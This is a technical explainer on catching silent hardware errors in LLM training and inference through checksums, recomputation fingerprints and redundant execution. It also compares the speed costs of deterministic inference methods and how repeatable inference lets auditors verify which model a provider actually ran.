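A replay starts only after something looks wrong, and by then the bad number may already be in the weights. Software can instead check calculations while they run. In 1984 Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham showed that a program can predict the sum of each row and column of a matrix product without using the product. Comparing these predictions with the product's actual sums tests the chip's result with little extra computation. Engineers call this method *algorithm-based fault tolerance* (ABFT).

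### How a checksum finds and repairs an error

Suppose a chip multiplies matrix A by matrix B to get C. Multiplying a matrix by a column of ones, written 1, adds up each of its rows. The row sums of C are therefore

C1 = (AB)1 = A(B1)

Both sides add the same products, grouped differently. For row i:

Σⱼ (Σₖ A[i,k]·B[k,j]) = Σₖ A[i,k]·(Σⱼ B[k,j])

The left side adds up row i of the product C. The right side adds up each row of B first and then multiplies by A, so it doesn't use C. If the two disagree, the chip made a mistake. Multiplying from the left by a row of ones, 1ᵀ, gives the matching rule for columns, 1ᵀC = (1ᵀA)B.

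For A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], the correct product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]], but suppose the chip returns 58 instead of 50. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, so the predicted row sums of the product are 1·11 + 2·15 = 41 and 3·11 + 4·15 = 93. The columns of A add up to 4 and 6, so the predicted column sums are 4·5 + 6·7 = 62 and 4·6 + 6·8 = 72.

| | Predicted sum | Sum of the chip's answer | Difference |
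|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 41 | 41 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 93 | 101 | **8** |
| Column 1 | 62 | 62 | 0 |
| Column 2 | 72 | 80 | **8** |

Only row 2 and column 2 don't match their checksums, so the error is where they cross. Both sums are 8 too high, so subtracting 8 from 58 restores the correct 50 without repeating the multiplication.

Row sums alone can also locate the error. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) describes a second row sum that weights each entry by its column number. For row 2, the predicted weighted sum is 143, but the chip's answer gives 43 + 2·58 = 159, a difference of 16. Dividing 16 by the difference of 8 in the unweighted sum gives 2, the number of the faulty column.

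This repair works only if each row has at most one error, and defective GPUs often produce more. The bad matrix unit at ByteDance mostly produced wrong numbers in runs of four. Suppose columns 1 and 3 of a row are both too high by 8. The plain difference is 16 and the weighted difference is 8 + 24 = 32. Their ratio is 2, so the program would change the correct number in column 2. It is safer to use the mismatch only to detect an error, then repeat the calculation.

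Checksums add few operations to a matrix multiplication. Multiplying an M×K matrix by a K×N matrix takes M·K·N multiplications, while the row check takes about K·N + M·K + M·N operations. If all three dimensions are 4,096, that is 50 million operations to check 69 billion, or 0.07%. Measured overhead is much higher, about 2% to 14%, probably because the check has to read whole matrices from memory and does its additions on slower circuits than the ones that multiply.

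Some errors pass the check:

- Errors can cancel. If 43 becomes 51 and 50 becomes 42, row 2 still adds up to 93, and only the column sums reveal the problem. If 19 and 50 are also each too high by 8, and 22 and 43 too low by 8, every row and column sum is correct and all four numbers are wrong.
- The inputs may already be wrong. If a memory fault changes the 8 in B to 9 before the multiplication starts, the chip correctly computes the wrong product, and the sums agree.

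An inference server could close part of the second gap because its weights do not change. If it saved the row sums of B when it loaded the weights, the predicted row sums of the product would still be 41 and 93, while the product computed with the damaged matrix would have row sums of 43 and 97.

### When rounding hides the error

Computers round, so the two sums rarely match exactly even on a healthy chip. The program has to accept differences up to some threshold. Setting it too low causes false alarms, and setting it too high lets real errors through.

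In bfloat16, rounding can change a row's sum by more than a hardware error does. Suppose a row of C has 1,000 entries of about 300. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers in that range are 2 apart, so storing each entry changes it by up to 1. These changes partly cancel, but the sum is typically off by about 18, enough to hide an entry that is wrong by 10.

The classical rule sets the threshold at K·u times the product of the largest row totals of A and B, where each total sums absolute values. Here K is the number of products in each sum, and u is the gap between 1 and the next larger number the format can store. The theory behind the rule requires K·u to be at most 0.01. With K = 4,096, it is about 0.0005 in float32, 4 in float16 and 32 in bfloat16. No correct row sum can exceed the product of the two row totals, so a bfloat16 threshold of 32 times that product would almost never raise an alarm.

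*Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) describes how this affected Amazon's tests on defective machines. In bfloat16, the checksums raised false alarms on healthy machines. In float32, where the classical rule is valid, they failed to flag corruption on 14 of the 15 defective machines. Amazon's researchers attributed the misses to errors too small, relative to the matrices, to exceed the threshold. Some of the misses may have another cause, since three of the 15 machines made no errors in the team's layer-by-layer test.

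Gao's team replaced the worst-case rule with an estimate of the rounding error that each row is likely to have. That depends on how widely the numbers in A and B vary. Calculating a variance exactly takes extra work, so the program uses an upper limit that needs only the largest, smallest and average value:

variance ≤ (largest − average) × (average − smallest)

For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, the limit is 3 × 2 = 6 and the true variance is 3.5. Overestimating the variance makes the threshold a little high, which avoids false alarms. The program then multiplies its estimate by a rounding factor that engineers measure once for each type of chip.

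In bfloat16 tests on an H100, the resulting thresholds were 48 to 158 times the actual rounding error, compared with 300 to 4,233 times for an earlier method. These thresholds caused no false alarms in 100,000 trials per setting. The method detected every flip in the top four exponent bits, at least 96.4% in the fifth, and 0% to 20% in the lowest. The paper nevertheless claims complete detection for the top five. On Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, fully protected matrix multiplication took 11.98% longer on average.

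Khosla measured the noise directly. He multiplied random 4,096 by 4,096 bfloat16 matrices 20,000 times on one NVIDIA T4 GPU and recorded about 80 million differences between predicted and actual row sums. He then fitted a statistical model to the largest 1% and extrapolated to a threshold that a healthy GPU should exceed in only one multiplication per million. Because each multiplication has 4,096 rows, this allows one false alarm per 4.1 billion rows, far beyond what he could observe. Finally, he flipped bits in the finished products:

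| Flipped bits | Detected with one flip | Detected with four flips |
|---|---|---|
| Upper four exponent bits | 83% | 100% |
| Lower four exponent bits | 69% | 98% |
| Sign bit | 78% | 100% |
| Upper four fraction bits | 5% | 12% |
| Lower three fraction bits | 0% | 0% |

Before collecting any data, Khosla set a goal of detecting 90% of single exponent flips, but the checksum detected only 76%. The missed flips in the fraction bits are less worrying, since such flips made no noticeable difference in the Berlin training experiments. But a defective GPU can repeat a small error for weeks, and a checksum with this threshold would never detect it. The study tested artificial flips on one GPU model, so it doesn't show how many real faults a checksum would catch.

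Khosla also published his mistakes, and two of them are easy to repeat. His first version added up all the row differences and compared one total per matrix. It detected none of 1,800 samples with sign or fraction flips, because the combined noise of thousands of rows hid each error. Another version counted the most extreme errors as undetected, because a flip can make a checksum infinite or NaN, and a test such as "difference > threshold" returns false for NaN. In some settings this mistake lowered the measured detection rate by up to 14 percentage points.

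The two studies seem to disagree about how matrix size affects detection. Khosla found that sign flips were about equally easy to detect when K ranged from 512 to 8,192. In one of Gao's tests, raising K from 1,024 to 4,096 cut the detection rate for the third-lowest exponent bit from 73% to 40%. The drop probably depends on whether the flipped bit was originally 0 or 1. The product's entries had a typical size of 32 in the smaller test and 64 in the larger. That bit is 0 in numbers from 2 up to 32, so a flip multiplies them by 16, but it is 1 in numbers from 32 up to 512, so a flip divides them by 16, which changes the row sum much less.

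### Adding up the numbers before they are rounded

Much of this noise is avoidable, because GPUs usually add up bfloat16 products in float32 and round only the result. In AEGIS, Lei and colleagues add up each row before that last rounding, so the rounding error never enters the sum. In the example of 1,000 entries of about 300, the noise falls from about 18 to well below 1, which makes an error of 10 easy to detect.

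The team tested this by adding errors of different sizes to calculations during training. The sizes in the table are multiples of the typical difference between the two float32 sums on a healthy GPU.

| Size of the error | Detected with bfloat16 sums | Detected with float32 sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 80% |
| 1 | 0% | 98% |
| 10 | 19% | 100% |
| 100 | 62% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

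ByteDance's production experience supports this. Float32 sums located every fault that checksums confirmed, and bfloat16 sums located none. Gao's team also reports that checking before the final rounding makes the test about 1,000 times more sensitive. But developers must rewrite the multiplication kernel to do this, and the check misses errors that occur afterwards, while the chip rounds the result or writes it to memory.

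### A simpler test that needs no sums

Altenbernd and colleagues tested a cheaper check on models that answer users. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how large an entry of C can be:

|C[i,j]| ≤ (length of row i of A) × (length of column j of B)

The length of a row or column is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the 2 by 2 example, row 2 of A has length √(3² + 4²) = 5 and column 2 of B has length √(6² + 8²) = 10. The entry can be at most 5 × 10 = 50, so 58 must be wrong. To save memory, the program uses one limit for the whole matrix, based on the longest row of A and the longest column of B. Here that limit is also 50, so the 19 in the top left could turn into 49 without raising an alarm.

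The limit is much looser in a real model. If a row and a column each hold 4,096 random numbers, the entry they produce is typically about a 64th of the limit. Errors that make a number smaller always pass the check, including the zeros that made up half the corrupted numbers in the gate-level simulation by NVIDIA and Duke University.

Even so, this test kept 99% of V-ABFT's fault-detection ability in the ordinary layers of four models with about seven or eight billion weights, and reduced the checking overhead by 87%. Neither method raised a false alarm. The researchers suggest that V-ABFT's thresholds may be similarly loose for these layers. If so, the result shows only that the simple test matches checksums with high thresholds, and it may not match the float32 sums in AEGIS.

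The simple test did much worse on the router of a mixture-of-experts model, where even small errors can change which expert is chosen. It had only 55% of V-ABFT's detection ability there, possibly because the router has only eight outputs per token, which makes V-ABFT's threshold tighter.

Both methods missed some faults that changed the generated text. A check on one multiplication can't detect a wrong number already in the key-value cache, because the later calculations that use it are correct.

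### How AEGIS checks a live training run

AEGIS runs a quick test during training and leaves a slower confirmation for later. After a matrix multiplication, the GPU compares the two sums. If they differ by more than the threshold, it saves just enough data to repeat the suspicious part. In the forward pass, that is one row of A and the matching row of C, since the weights in B stay in memory. AEGIS later repeats the multiplication for that row and compares the result with the saved row of C bit by bit, which works only because ByteDance makes its kernels deterministic.

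GPUs that hold different layers of a large model often wait for data from one another. AEGIS repeats suspicious calculations during these gaps and reserves a short period at the end of each step for any that remain. An alarm leads to a repeat instead of stopping the run, so a false alarm takes little time and AEGIS can keep its alarm threshold low. It raises the threshold after an alarm, for example by doubling it, and lowers it again after a period without alarms.

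Attention needs a different check because it contains a softmax, which does not preserve sums in the way that multiplication does. Lei's team found a shortcut in the backward pass. Let P be the matrix of attention weights, in which every row adds up to 1. Let dO be the gradient that enters attention from the next layer, and dV the gradient that attention passes back to the values. Then dV = PᵀdO, and the column sums are

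1ᵀdV = (1ᵀPᵀ)dO = 1ᵀdO

so each column of dV must have the same sum as the matching column of dO. For example, let P = [[0.75, 0.25], [0.5, 0.5]] and let one column of dO be (4, 8). The matching column of dV is (0.75·4 + 0.5·8, 0.25·4 + 0.5·8) = (7, 5), and both columns add up to 12. If a fault changes 0.75 to 0.25, dV becomes (5, 5), which adds up to only 10.

This comparison also covers several earlier calculations. The backward pass recomputes the attention scores but reuses the softmax denominator that the GPU saved in the forward pass. If the scores were wrong in only one pass, the rows of P no longer add up to 1 and the sums differ. But if a query or key was already wrong when it reached attention, both passes use the same wrong number, the rows still add up to 1, and the check misses the error. Xia's team found that such errors did the most lasting damage of any in the forward pass.

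AEGIS's most productive check compares results that training already computes twice. To save memory, training programs discard many intermediate results in the forward pass and recompute them in the backward pass. AEGIS reduces each copy to a *fingerprint* by combining all its numbers with XOR, which records whether each bit position has an odd or even number of ones. If one bit changes, the fingerprint changes, so any difference between the two fingerprints means an error occurred. AEGIS needs to compare only the last result in a chain of calculations, because an earlier error normally carries through to it unless rounding removes the difference.

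Fingerprints caught 12 of AEGIS's 18 incidents, while checksums and related warnings caught six. Fingerprints cover more kinds of calculation, including RMSNorm, and checksums ran on only a sample of operations. AEGIS produces the warnings by comparing GPUs that hold copies of the same layers. It reports a GPU whose checksum difference is far above the normal range, for example a million times as large, even without proof of an error. Of 21 warnings, 11 came from GPUs with faults that engineers could reproduce, and three occurred early in training, when a model's numbers are still unusual.

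Lei's team also ran the system ten times on each of the eight faulty machines described earlier. AEGIS caught all eight, though no single method did. As with SDCHunter's perfect score, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because AEGIS had probably found at least some of these machines originally. AEGIS could also miss a GPU that makes exactly the same mistake every time, as a replay on the same chip can. All the faults the team saw were intermittent, but it is hard to know whether this is true of defective GPUs in general or only of those AEGIS can catch.

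In production, AEGIS slowed training by 0.86%, the equivalent of 86 GPUs in a cluster of 10,000. The team reached this figure by adjusting how many operations it sampled. In tests on models with 70 billion and 268 billion weights, checking every multiplication by rows alone added about 1.6% overhead. Adding column sums, which AEGIS needs to check the gradients of the weights, raised the overhead to about 2.4%.

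### Running the calculation twice or three times

Repeating a whole calculation catches errors that checksums miss, including those in softmax, normalization and the optimizer. Running every step on two machines doubles the compute, and a mismatch shows that one machine is wrong but not which. With a third machine, a majority vote identifies the faulty one. If the answers are 50, 58 and 50, the second machine is at fault. On a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, full duplication would require 10,000 more GPUs and triplication 20,000 more. Gao's team puts the overhead of duplication above 200%, but gives no measurement or source.

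As with replay, the copies should run on different chips, because a chip that always makes the same mistake would agree with itself.

Developers can reduce the extra computation by checking only some steps. Meta has described *shadow nodes*, extra machines that repeat training steps so that software can compare their results with those of the main machines. Google's Ironwood chip does its own sampling in hardware. A system that repeats 1% of all calculations has a 1% chance of catching any particular error, so it would take about 100 hours on average to catch a GPU that makes one error an hour. Sampling therefore suits lasting defects, but at this rate it would miss 99% of errors from isolated particle strikes.

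Redundant execution can also reduce its extra work by using computation that training already repeats. Xia and colleagues describe a system called SpareTrain that checks the whole computation by running it twice. It counts the results that training already recomputes as one of the two copies, and does the rest of the duplicate work while GPUs would otherwise be idle.

Xia's own system, TrainSDC, recomputes only queries and keys, because errors there barely change the loss. Each GPU computes them twice and compares fingerprints of the results. A plain XOR fingerprint misses two flips in the same bit position of different numbers, so TrainSDC adds a second fingerprint that mixes in each number's position.

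For the rest of the forward pass, TrainSDC measures how much each attention or feed-forward layer changes the size of the running total that the model passes from layer to layer. It compares each GPU's change with the median of the others. If the typical size grows from 10 to 11 on most GPUs but from 10 to 40 on one, TrainSDC flags that GPU as suspect and repeats the step. Together with the gradient scaling described earlier, these checks slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%.

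TrainSDC assumes that a fault will not affect both computations in the same way. This assumption is reasonable for particle strikes but less so for a permanently defective GPU. The researchers tested TrainSDC only with errors they injected themselves.

### Protecting a model that answers users

An inference server runs no backward pass, so it can't use AEGIS's attention rule or its recomputed results. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *FT-Transformer* that checking each step of attention with a separate kernel is slow, because the GPU has to write large intermediate matrices to memory and read them back. They therefore put the attention calculation and its checks into a single kernel, which uses checksums for the multiplications and, for some other steps, tests whether values lie in a plausible range. The protection added 13.9% overhead on average and ran 3.7 to 7.6 times faster than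 separate checks.

*Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) proposes building a single check for the whole attention operation into future chips. Each output of attention is a weighted average of value vectors. If the chip adds an entry to every value vector holding the sum of its other entries, the averaging carries that entry through to the output, where it should equal the sum of the output's other entries. For example, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on the vectors (2, 6) and (4, 0), whose sums are 8 and 4, the output is (2.5, 4.5). Its entries add up to 7, and the extra entry is 0.75·8 + 0.25·4, also 7. In simulated designs, the checking circuits added an average of 4.55% to the chip's area and 1.53% to its power use. The check missed between 0.3% and 0.5% of injected bit flips.

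Developers can also protect only the most vulnerable parts. Huang and colleagues propose checksums only for layers whose output vector is the same length as their input or shorter, because shortening the vector concentrated errors in their tests. They also propose generating the first token of each answer twice and comparing the two. Both attempts would reuse the key-value cache built from the prompt, so the check adds one step, about 0.2% of the steps in a 500-token answer. But if a fault corrupted that cache while the model was reading the prompt, both attempts would probably produce the same wrong token.

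In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) go further and ignore errors that don't matter. They study chips that multiply 8-bit integers and keep 32-bit results. Integer addition involves no rounding, so the two sums match exactly unless there is a fault, and no threshold is needed to detect one. ReaLM uses a threshold to decide whether an error is worth correcting, based on the number and size of the errors. A few large errors did serious damage in parts of the model that feed directly into a normalization layer, but little elsewhere.

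ReaLM saves electricity by running a chip at a lower voltage, which causes more timing errors, and correcting only the harmful ones. It used up to 35.83% less energy than earlier approaches and added 1.42% to the chip's area. The researchers leave out lasting faults, which they consider relatively easy to detect, but ByteDance's experience contradicts that assumption.

### Cost against coverage

The costs below are not directly comparable, because some are shares of a whole training run and others are shares of one operation.

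| Method | Extra cost | What it can catch | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of everything | About 200% of compute | Almost any hardware error, and which machine made it | Bugs that all copies share |
| Two copies of everything | About 100% of compute | Almost any hardware error | Which copy is wrong |
| FT-Transformer | 13.9% of attention time | Errors in attention | Other layers |
| V-ABFT | 11.98% of multiplication time | Large errors in matrix multiplication | Most flips in the lowest exponent bit and the fraction |
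| TrainSDC | 1.65% to 6.76% of training time | Errors in queries and keys, and large errors elsewhere | Errors that repeat identically |
| Cauchy–Schwarz limit | Under 5% of generation time | Numbers that become far too large | Numbers that become too small, and attention |
| AEGIS, every multiplication | About 2.4% of training time | Errors in multiplication, attention and recomputed layers | Operations it does not monitor |
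| AEGIS, sampled | 0.86% of training time | The same, but only some of the multiplications | Rare errors in unsampled multiplications |

For training, the evidence favours AEGIS. It is the only system here with a published record on real faults in production, and it has the lowest overhead, at 0.86%, or about 19 hours over a 90-day run. Zheng's team at the same company estimated that one well-hidden fault could force developers to repeat about 1.5% of a run, or 32 hours, so preventing a single such case would save more time than AEGIS uses.

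## Making inference deterministic, and what it costs

Checksums and repeated calculations catch chips that compute wrongly. Healthy chips can still give different answers to the same request, because the number of requests in a batch changes the order in which kernels add numbers. Engineers can remove this variation by making the order depend only on the request. The three operations in a language model that add long lists of numbers are RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention, and Thinking Machines designed a batch-invariant version of each.

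### Fixing the order of every sum

RMSNorm sums the squares of the numbers in each token's vector. A batch-invariant kernel gives each vector to a single core, so the order of additions within a vector doesn't depend on how many vectors there are. When there are fewer vectors than cores, the kernel leaves the spare cores idle instead of splitting the sums among them. This loses little time because small batches finish quickly.

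For matrix multiplication, NVIDIA's standard library chooses among many kernels according to the size of the matrices. The batch-invariant version uses one tile size and one type of instruction for every size, and never splits a sum between cores. With these restrictions, Thinking Machines lost about 20% of the standard library's speed. *LLM-42*, by Gond, Kamath and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2026), reports a larger loss with the same kernels on one layer of an eight-billion-weight model. The standard library peaked at 527 trillion operations per second. The batch-invariant kernel peaked at 194 trillion, partly because it doesn't use some newer features of the H100.

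Attention is harder to make deterministic because some of the tokens it sums over may already be in the key-value cache, and processing them separately from the new ones changes the result. Writing the new keys and values into the cache before the kernel starts fixes this, because the kernel then always processes one continuous list.

Attention also needs to split its sums. When a model is generating text, each request adds only one token at a time, so a kernel that kept every sum on one core could leave most of the GPU idle. Ordinary kernels choose the number of parts according to how many cores are free. The batch-invariant kernel instead fixes the size of each part:

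| Method | How it splits a sum over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Fixed number of parts (here four) | 250, 250, 250, 250 |
| Fixed size of part (here 256) | 256, 256, 256, 232 |

Splitting the tokens into fixed-size chunks of 256 keeps the boundaries after tokens 256, 512 and 768. If the kernel instead divides them into a number of chunks that depends on the batch, the boundaries move whenever that number changes.

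Thinking Machines timed these kernels in vLLM on one GPU, with Qwen3-8B answering 1,000 requests in 90 to 110 tokens each. The default version took 26 seconds and the first deterministic version took 55 seconds. An improved attention kernel cut that to 42 seconds, 62% longer than the default. The company had made little effort to optimize the kernels.

### Deterministic modes in SGLang and vLLM

The open-source inference program SGLang added a deterministic mode in September 2025. The mode required a change in how SGLang divides long prompts into chunks, because a chunk could end partway through one part of an attention sum. Chunks now end only at multiples of the part size, which is 2,048 tokens in LMSYS's example. In tests on Qwen3-8B, inference took 34% longer on average in this mode with the two faster attention kernels. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

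In 2026 Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, tested newer versions of SGLang's mode and a similar one in vLLM. On a single H100 running Llama-3.1-8B, SGLang's mode raised the median response time by 39% to 49%. With larger models on four H100s, the slowdowns were much greater:

| Program | Time per output token, relative to the normal mode |
|---|---|
| SGLang, deterministic | 1.59 to 6.34 times |
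| vLLM, deterministic | 2.83 to 10.3 times |

The highest figures include waiting time, because requests queue when they arrive faster than the slower server can answer them. Time per step is a better measure of the extra computation. In five multi-GPU tests, a step in SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.36 to 2.00 times as long as a normal step. The measurements also come from the developers of a competing system.

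Both modes are slow because they use one conservative kernel for each operation and don't split attention sums. Xin's team noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant once their settings are fixed, and that the batch affects the result only through the program that chooses those settings. Their system, Detent, analyses that program to find the few values that must stay constant. For Llama-3.1-70B there are six, three for attention and three for all-reduce.

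Detent then spends about 10 to 20 minutes finding the fastest settings for the expected traffic. Tuned this way, it took 4% to 17% longer per token than the normal mode. If the traffic changes without retuning, the advantage can disappear. In the worst case, long documents took 4.17 times as long with settings tuned for short chats as with the right settings.

Writing batch-invariant kernels also takes skilled labour. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its model, describes a pair of kernels for generating text that add numbers in the same order and, by the company's own assessment, have negligible overhead. Bao and colleagues automated part of the work by rejecting any AI-written kernel that failed a check for batch invariance. This raised the share of invariant kernels from 67.6% to 91.9%, and the kernels kept 91.8% of the original speedup.

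### Checking the tokens afterwards

LLM-42, a system by Gond and colleagues, uses the fast kernels even though their results vary, and corrects the text later. This works because rounding differences rarely change a token, and most kernels give a row the same result wherever it sits in the batch, as long as the batch size doesn't change.

Suppose the last confirmed word is "The" and the fast kernels continue with "cat sat down". LLM-42 feeds "The cat sat down" back into the model in a pass of fixed size, and at each position the model predicts the next word. If it predicts "cat", "sat" and "quietly", LLM-42 keeps "cat sat", replaces "down" with "quietly" and continues from there. Users see only confirmed text. LLM-42 also overwrites the cached keys and values with those from the checking pass, because the old ones could carry rounding differences into later words.

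Checking a larger window of tokens uses the GPU more efficiently but causes more recomputation. The server recomputed 6.81% of tokens when it checked 32 at a time and 46.41% when it checked 256 at a time. LLM-42 therefore checks small windows from several requests in one pass.

The main advantage of LLM-42 is that users can ask for determinism on individual requests. In one test, only one of the 11 requests a server handled needed a repeatable answer. The server produced 931 tokens per second in normal mode, 415 in SGLang's deterministic mode and 911 with LLM-42.

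LLM-42 suits servers where few requests need determinism. Xin's team adapted it to a newer version of SGLang, whose own deterministic mode was 1.76 times as fast as in the version Gond's team had tested. LLM-42 still had lower response times than that mode when 10% of requests were deterministic, but much higher ones when half were. Gond's team had reported a 3% increase in median response time when 2% of requests were deterministic. Xin's figures imply an increase of 20% to 25%, so the slowdown seems to depend heavily on the version of SGLang.

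Another approach keeps the standard kernels and fixes the batch size, as in the CoRun experiments described earlier. Zhao and colleagues do this by filling empty places in the batch with padding. *BlockLock* (2026) describes a similar system that protects a chosen request while still processing the prompts of other requests in a shared batch.

### Why a different GPU gives different bits

Batch-invariant kernels make a request's result independent of other requests, but not of the GPU. Cooper and colleagues identify two reasons.

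Software often adapts a kernel to the GPU's number of cores, which is 108 on the A100, 114 on the H100 and 142 on the L40S. For one matrix multiplication, a common rule for using all the cores would split each sum into 2 parts on the A100, 8 on the L40S and 16 on the H100. Even if engineers fix the number of parts, results can still differ because the tensor cores add numbers in ways that NVIDIA does not document and that vary between generations. In nine test multiplications with fixed settings in TF32, the A100 and L40S always produced the same results as each other, but their results never matched the H100's.

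Greater precision makes such differences less likely to change a token, but running a model entirely in float32 takes about twice the memory and time of bfloat16. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast stores weights in bfloat16 and converts them to float32 just before each multiplication, which uses 34% less memory than keeping the whole model in float32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged between combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size.

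LayerCast cannot guarantee agreement. Cooper's team measured the gap between the scores of the two most likely tokens at 2.6 million positions. For small gaps, the share of positions with a gap below a given size was roughly proportional to that size. Making rounding errors ten times smaller therefore makes changed tokens about ten times rarer but does not eliminate them.

The team's own system, ReproFuse, eliminates the differences in the layers that multiply by weight matrices. It avoids tensor cores and uses only the GPU's general-purpose units, which follow a published standard that fixes every bit of a float32 result. It also splits each sum according to its length, regardless of the number of cores, and adds the parts in a fixed order.

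ReproFuse's multiplications matched bit for bit on the A100, the L40S and the H100. The team then ran three models with 3 to 8 billion weights on four benchmarks and counted the problems on which at least two GPU types produced different text:

| Method | Problems with different text |
|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 31% to 100% |
| LayerCast | 0% to 0.51% |
| ReproFuse | 0%, except one problem on one benchmark |

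The exception came from the attention kernel on the H100, which ReproFuse had not replaced, and the final answer was still the same. Each test used a single GPU. The kernels described earlier that fix the order across several GPUs were designed for changes in the number of GPUs rather than their type.

Without tensor cores, a typical multiplication took 2.4 times as long as in TF32 when generating text and 5.6 times as long when reading prompts. ReproFuse was still 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast, mainly because it reads 16-bit weights from memory and converts them inside the chip, whereas LayerCast first writes a float32 copy to memory.

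| Method | Guarantee | Where it applies | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCast | Usually the same text | Different GPU types, GPU counts and batch sizes | Probably about twice the time of bfloat16 |
| SGLang's and vLLM's modes | Identical bits for any batch | One fixed setup | 39% to 49% longer responses on one GPU (SGLang), 1.59 to 10.3 times the time per token on four |
| Detent | Identical bits for any batch | One fixed setup and set of tuned values | 1.04 to 1.17 times the time per token |
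| LLM-42 | Identical tokens for chosen requests | One GPU type | From 3% longer responses to several times longer, depending on the share of deterministic requests |
| ReproFuse | Identical bits in weight multiplications | Three NVIDIA GPU types | 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast |

### Debugging and repeatable tests

With deterministic inference, a developer can save a request that produced a bad answer and replay it exactly, without first checking whether a different batch changed the result. Gond and colleagues note that determinism also helps isolate bugs that appear only with certain batch sizes. In reinforcement learning, it lets the generator and the trainer compute identical probabilities.

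Xin's team tested how much determinism affects benchmark scores by giving Qwen3-30B-A3B 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of traffic. In SGLang's normal mode, the text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. The changes largely cancelled out, and the scores were 93.71%, 93.93% and 94.01%. In the deterministic mode, the text never changed, so the model got the same 84 problems wrong every time and always scored 93.63%.

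A repeatable score can still depend on arbitrary choices. Detent used different settings for light and heavy traffic, and each gave repeatable answers, but the scores were 93.48% and 94.16%. This gap of nine problems is larger than the spread of scores in the normal mode, though it is small enough to be chance. Determinism makes the same rounding errors recur on every run, but it doesn't make the results correct. Software bugs can be repeatable too, such as the PyTorch fault that returned the same wrong values on two Apple computers.

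### Checking which model a provider ran

A company that sells access to a model could save money by secretly running a smaller or more coarsely rounded version. With deterministic inference, an auditor who has the same weights, GPU type, software and settings can rerun a request and compare the results bit by bit.

The auditor can feed the finished text into the model instead of generating the answer again. This is faster because the GPU can process many tokens at once. In Gond's measurements, the time per token fell from 0.75 to 0.05 milliseconds as the number of tokens per pass rose to 512. The method works only if processing the finished text gives bitwise the same results as generating it. Detent achieved this for all 512 sampled answers in each of three models.

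If a provider substituted another model on 5% of requests, rechecking 60 random requests would catch at least one substitution about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). A mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty, since a defective GPU or a software update would also cause one.

An auditor may not have the provider's type of GPU. Cooper's team describes Hawkeye, a system that imitates the arithmetic of NVIDIA's tensor cores on an ordinary processor but is about ten times slower. Xin's team also lists TOPLOC and DiFR, which verify inference while tolerating some numerical noise.

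Measurements by Cooper's team give a rough idea of how much noise such methods face. In bfloat16, texts generated on different GPU types first diverged after an average of 65 to 208 tokens, depending on the model and benchmark. An auditor using another type of GPU might therefore disagree with an honest provider on about ten tokens in a 1,000-token answer. A substitute model that chose differently on one token in ten would cause about 100 disagreements, which is easy to detect. But to distinguish a slight change that altered only one extra token in 1,000 from noise, the auditor would need roughly 100,000 tokens and a precise estimate of the normal rate of disagreement. An exact comparison could reveal the same change in a single answer.

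### The case against deterministic inference

Joshi and colleagues point out that one deterministic answer doesn't show how often a model fails, which is also an objection to deterministic inference. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in 2% of its sampled answers to a certain question, but its greedy answer is safe. A tester using deterministic greedy decoding could ask the question 1,000 times, get the same safe answer each time, and conclude that the model never fails.

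This is a strong argument against testing a model with greedy decoding alone, but deterministic arithmetic doesn't require greedy decoding. SGLang can sample repeatably by computing a random-looking number for each candidate token from a seed, adding it to the token's score and picking the highest total. The numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, so each token is picked with exactly its intended probability.

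For example, if two tokens have scores of 1 and 0, their probabilities are 73% and 27%. One seed might add 0.2 and 0.5 to the scores, making them 1.2 and 0.5, so the sampler chooses the first token. Another might add −0.5 and 1.1, making them 0.5 and 1.1, so it chooses the second. Reusing either seed gives the same choice. With 1,000 different seeds, the tester would expect about 20 dangerous answers and could replay each one to investigate it.

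Testers can still see the range of a deterministic model's outputs by varying the sampling seed. But they have to run many seeds, and determinism makes this more expensive by slowing the server. Estimating how often a model fails doesn't require bitwise repeatability, since ordinary sampling gives the same information. A user who asks a question twice to see whether the model is consistent learns nothing if the server reuses the seed.

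Existing software doesn't always give the same answer for the same seed either. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's seeded answers stayed the same when every request in the batch used plain random sampling, but changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used greedy decoding or sampled only from the most likely tokens.

Gond's team also considers determinism undesirable for some uses, such as creative writing, and makes it optional for each request. That seems a better default for public services than making every answer deterministic, because users who need an exact replay can ask for one and the others avoid the overhead.
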